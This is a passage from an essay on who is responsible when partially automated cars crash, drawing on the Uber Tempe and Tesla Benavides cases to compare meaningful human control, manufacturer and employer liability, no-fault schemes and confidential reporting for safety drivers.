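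Critics reply that people can be responsible for using a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict, just as someone who releases a dangerous dog is responsible without knowing whom it will bite. This seems right about Tempe. Uber could not have predicted that its software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle and then a bicycle, but it knew the software was experimental and that pedestrians sometimes cross outside crosswalks. Its training for safety drivers covered jaywalkers.

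The limits of human attention could still create a gap, but only in blame. If Uber had kept two safety drivers in the car, monitored them in real time and given them frequent breaks, and both had briefly lost concentration at the wrong moment, perhaps nobody would have been blameworthy. The same is true of many accidents that involve no automation, and Uber could still have owed Herzberg's family compensation and an explanation.

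### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners argued that having a person press a button was not enough. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which they also applied to automated vehicles. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, such as the need to avoid a pedestrian. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

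Uber's car failed the first condition when it did not respond to a woman crossing outside a crosswalk. It arguably failed the second too, because although Vasquez was in the driver's seat, nobody at the company appears to have taken responsibility for checking whether one person could watch the system reliably for hours. The account is valuable because a supervisor's presence alone does not satisfy it, and because it lets engineers improve control through design instead of asking more of the driver.

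The account's weakness is that both conditions are matters of degree. Almost every system responds to some human reasons, and a company can nearly always name an engineer who understands it fairly well. Without a threshold, a regulator could not use the conditions to reject a vehicle, and a manufacturer could claim to meet them with little risk of contradiction. A regulator could check how often supervisors notice and correct staged failures, although this would cover only part of what the two philosophers meant.

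### Comparing remedies

If a supervisor was only partly to blame, or not at all, the injured person still needs compensation and somebody still has to fix the system. Lawmakers can arrange this in at least four ways, and can combine them.

| Remedy | Who pays the injured person | Who gains a reason to be careful | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for the manufacturer or operator | The company | The people who design the system | Prices may rise and companies may withdraw useful features |
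| Employer duties | The employer or its insurer, if a breach causes harm | Managers who set shifts and staffing | Private motorists have no employer |
| Shared fault | Each person at fault, in proportion | Everyone at fault | Some may not pay, and courts have to put numbers on blame |
| No-fault compensation | An insurer or public fund | Nobody, unless the payer recovers its costs | A claim can end without an explanation |

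Britain's statutory immunity will protect a user-in-charge but not the driver of a Level 2 car. American courts can hold some manufacturers of Level 2 systems liable under product liability law, as in Benavides. The argument for holding manufacturers liable is that they choose the warnings and lockouts and have data from every car they sell, while a motorist sees only her own car.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that such verdicts would make manufacturers the insurers of every injury involving their products. That overstates the effect of a verdict that assigned Tesla a third of the compensation. The concern about punitive damages is more serious because manufacturers cannot easily predict them. If liability kept an effective safety system off the market, more people could die. The weight of this concern depends on the system, and the American insurance and crash records offered little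 evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

An employer can provide breaks, a second person or real-time monitoring, which a safety driver can't arrange for herself. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that detect when a driver looks away, expanded its training and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The company could have done much of this before Herzberg died. A legal duty to take such precautions would let inspectors enforce them before a crash happens. Courts also commonly make employers pay for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, so an injured person doesn't have to depend on a safety driver's savings.

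Dividing fault fits both crashes, since the person and the company each failed. But percentages look more precise than they are, because there is no common unit for comparing a dropped phone with the absence of a camera. If each defendant pays only its own share (Tesla did not have to cover McGee's), the injured person bears the loss when a defendant cannot pay. If any defendant can be made to pay the whole amount, a wealthy company with a small share of the fault may end up paying nearly everything.

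New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries through a public no-fault scheme since 1974, and in return people generally cannot sue for compensation for those injuries. Under Britain's narrower 2018 statute on self-driving cars, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The British arrangement seems better suited to failures of attention than a lawsuit like Benavides, in which the court entered its judgment more than six years after the crash. The victim does not have to prove that the supervisor's lapse was avoidable, and the companies can argue about that afterwards. But the statute would not help people injured by Level 2 cars unless lawmakers extended it to them.

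Paying compensation does not fulfill the duty to explain what happened. Federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays. Courts must rely on other evidence, and the manufacturer may hold much of it. Marquette University Law School notes suggestions at the Benavides trial that Tesla had deleted crash data that its cars would normally keep. A duty to preserve and share this data would help both investigators and supervisors, regardless of who pays.

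### Whether relieved supervisors would pay less attention

A law that excuses supervisors could make them careless. Someone who knows that the company will pay and that they won't be prosecuted may be more willing to watch a film while supervising. This is a reasonable concern about distractions people choose, but punishment can't prevent lapses in attention that they can't control.

Suppose safety drivers face 1,000 critical events. They miss 10 through lapses that no reasonable effort would have prevented and 40 because they are looking at phones. If the threat of punishment halves the misses caused by phone use, the total falls from 50 to 30. No threat, however severe, can bring it below 10. The law could therefore stop punishing the unavoidable lapses without reducing safety, as long as courts could distinguish them from the misses caused by phone use.

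A driver's word alone often could not establish whether her mind had wandered or she had been using her phone. If anyone could escape punishment by claiming that her mind had wandered, the threat of punishment would deter phone use less. A cabin camera could show a phone in her hand, but it could not show whether her mind had wandered. Requiring prosecutors to prove a visible distraction would let some careless people go, which seems better than convicting people for an ordinary human limit.

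Motivation can improve attention somewhat, as Mackworth's telephone call did. But a driver who looks away already risks her life, so the threat of a fine or prison probably adds little motivation. That threat may matter more for remote staff, whose mistakes do not endanger them physically, though their employer can check their work and retrain or dismiss them.

Blaming the supervisor for every missed hazard also gives her employer less reason to pay for a second person or review its camera footage. A rule that excuses her for unavoidable lapses and makes the employer pay for them would encourage it to design a job that people can do.

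The threat of punishment can also discourage people from explaining what happened. American aviation has addressed this since the 1970s with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or the suspension of her licence. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents do not qualify. A similar scheme for safety drivers would not have protected Vasquez after the crash, but it could have let her colleagues safely report that they were losing concentration before anybody was hurt.
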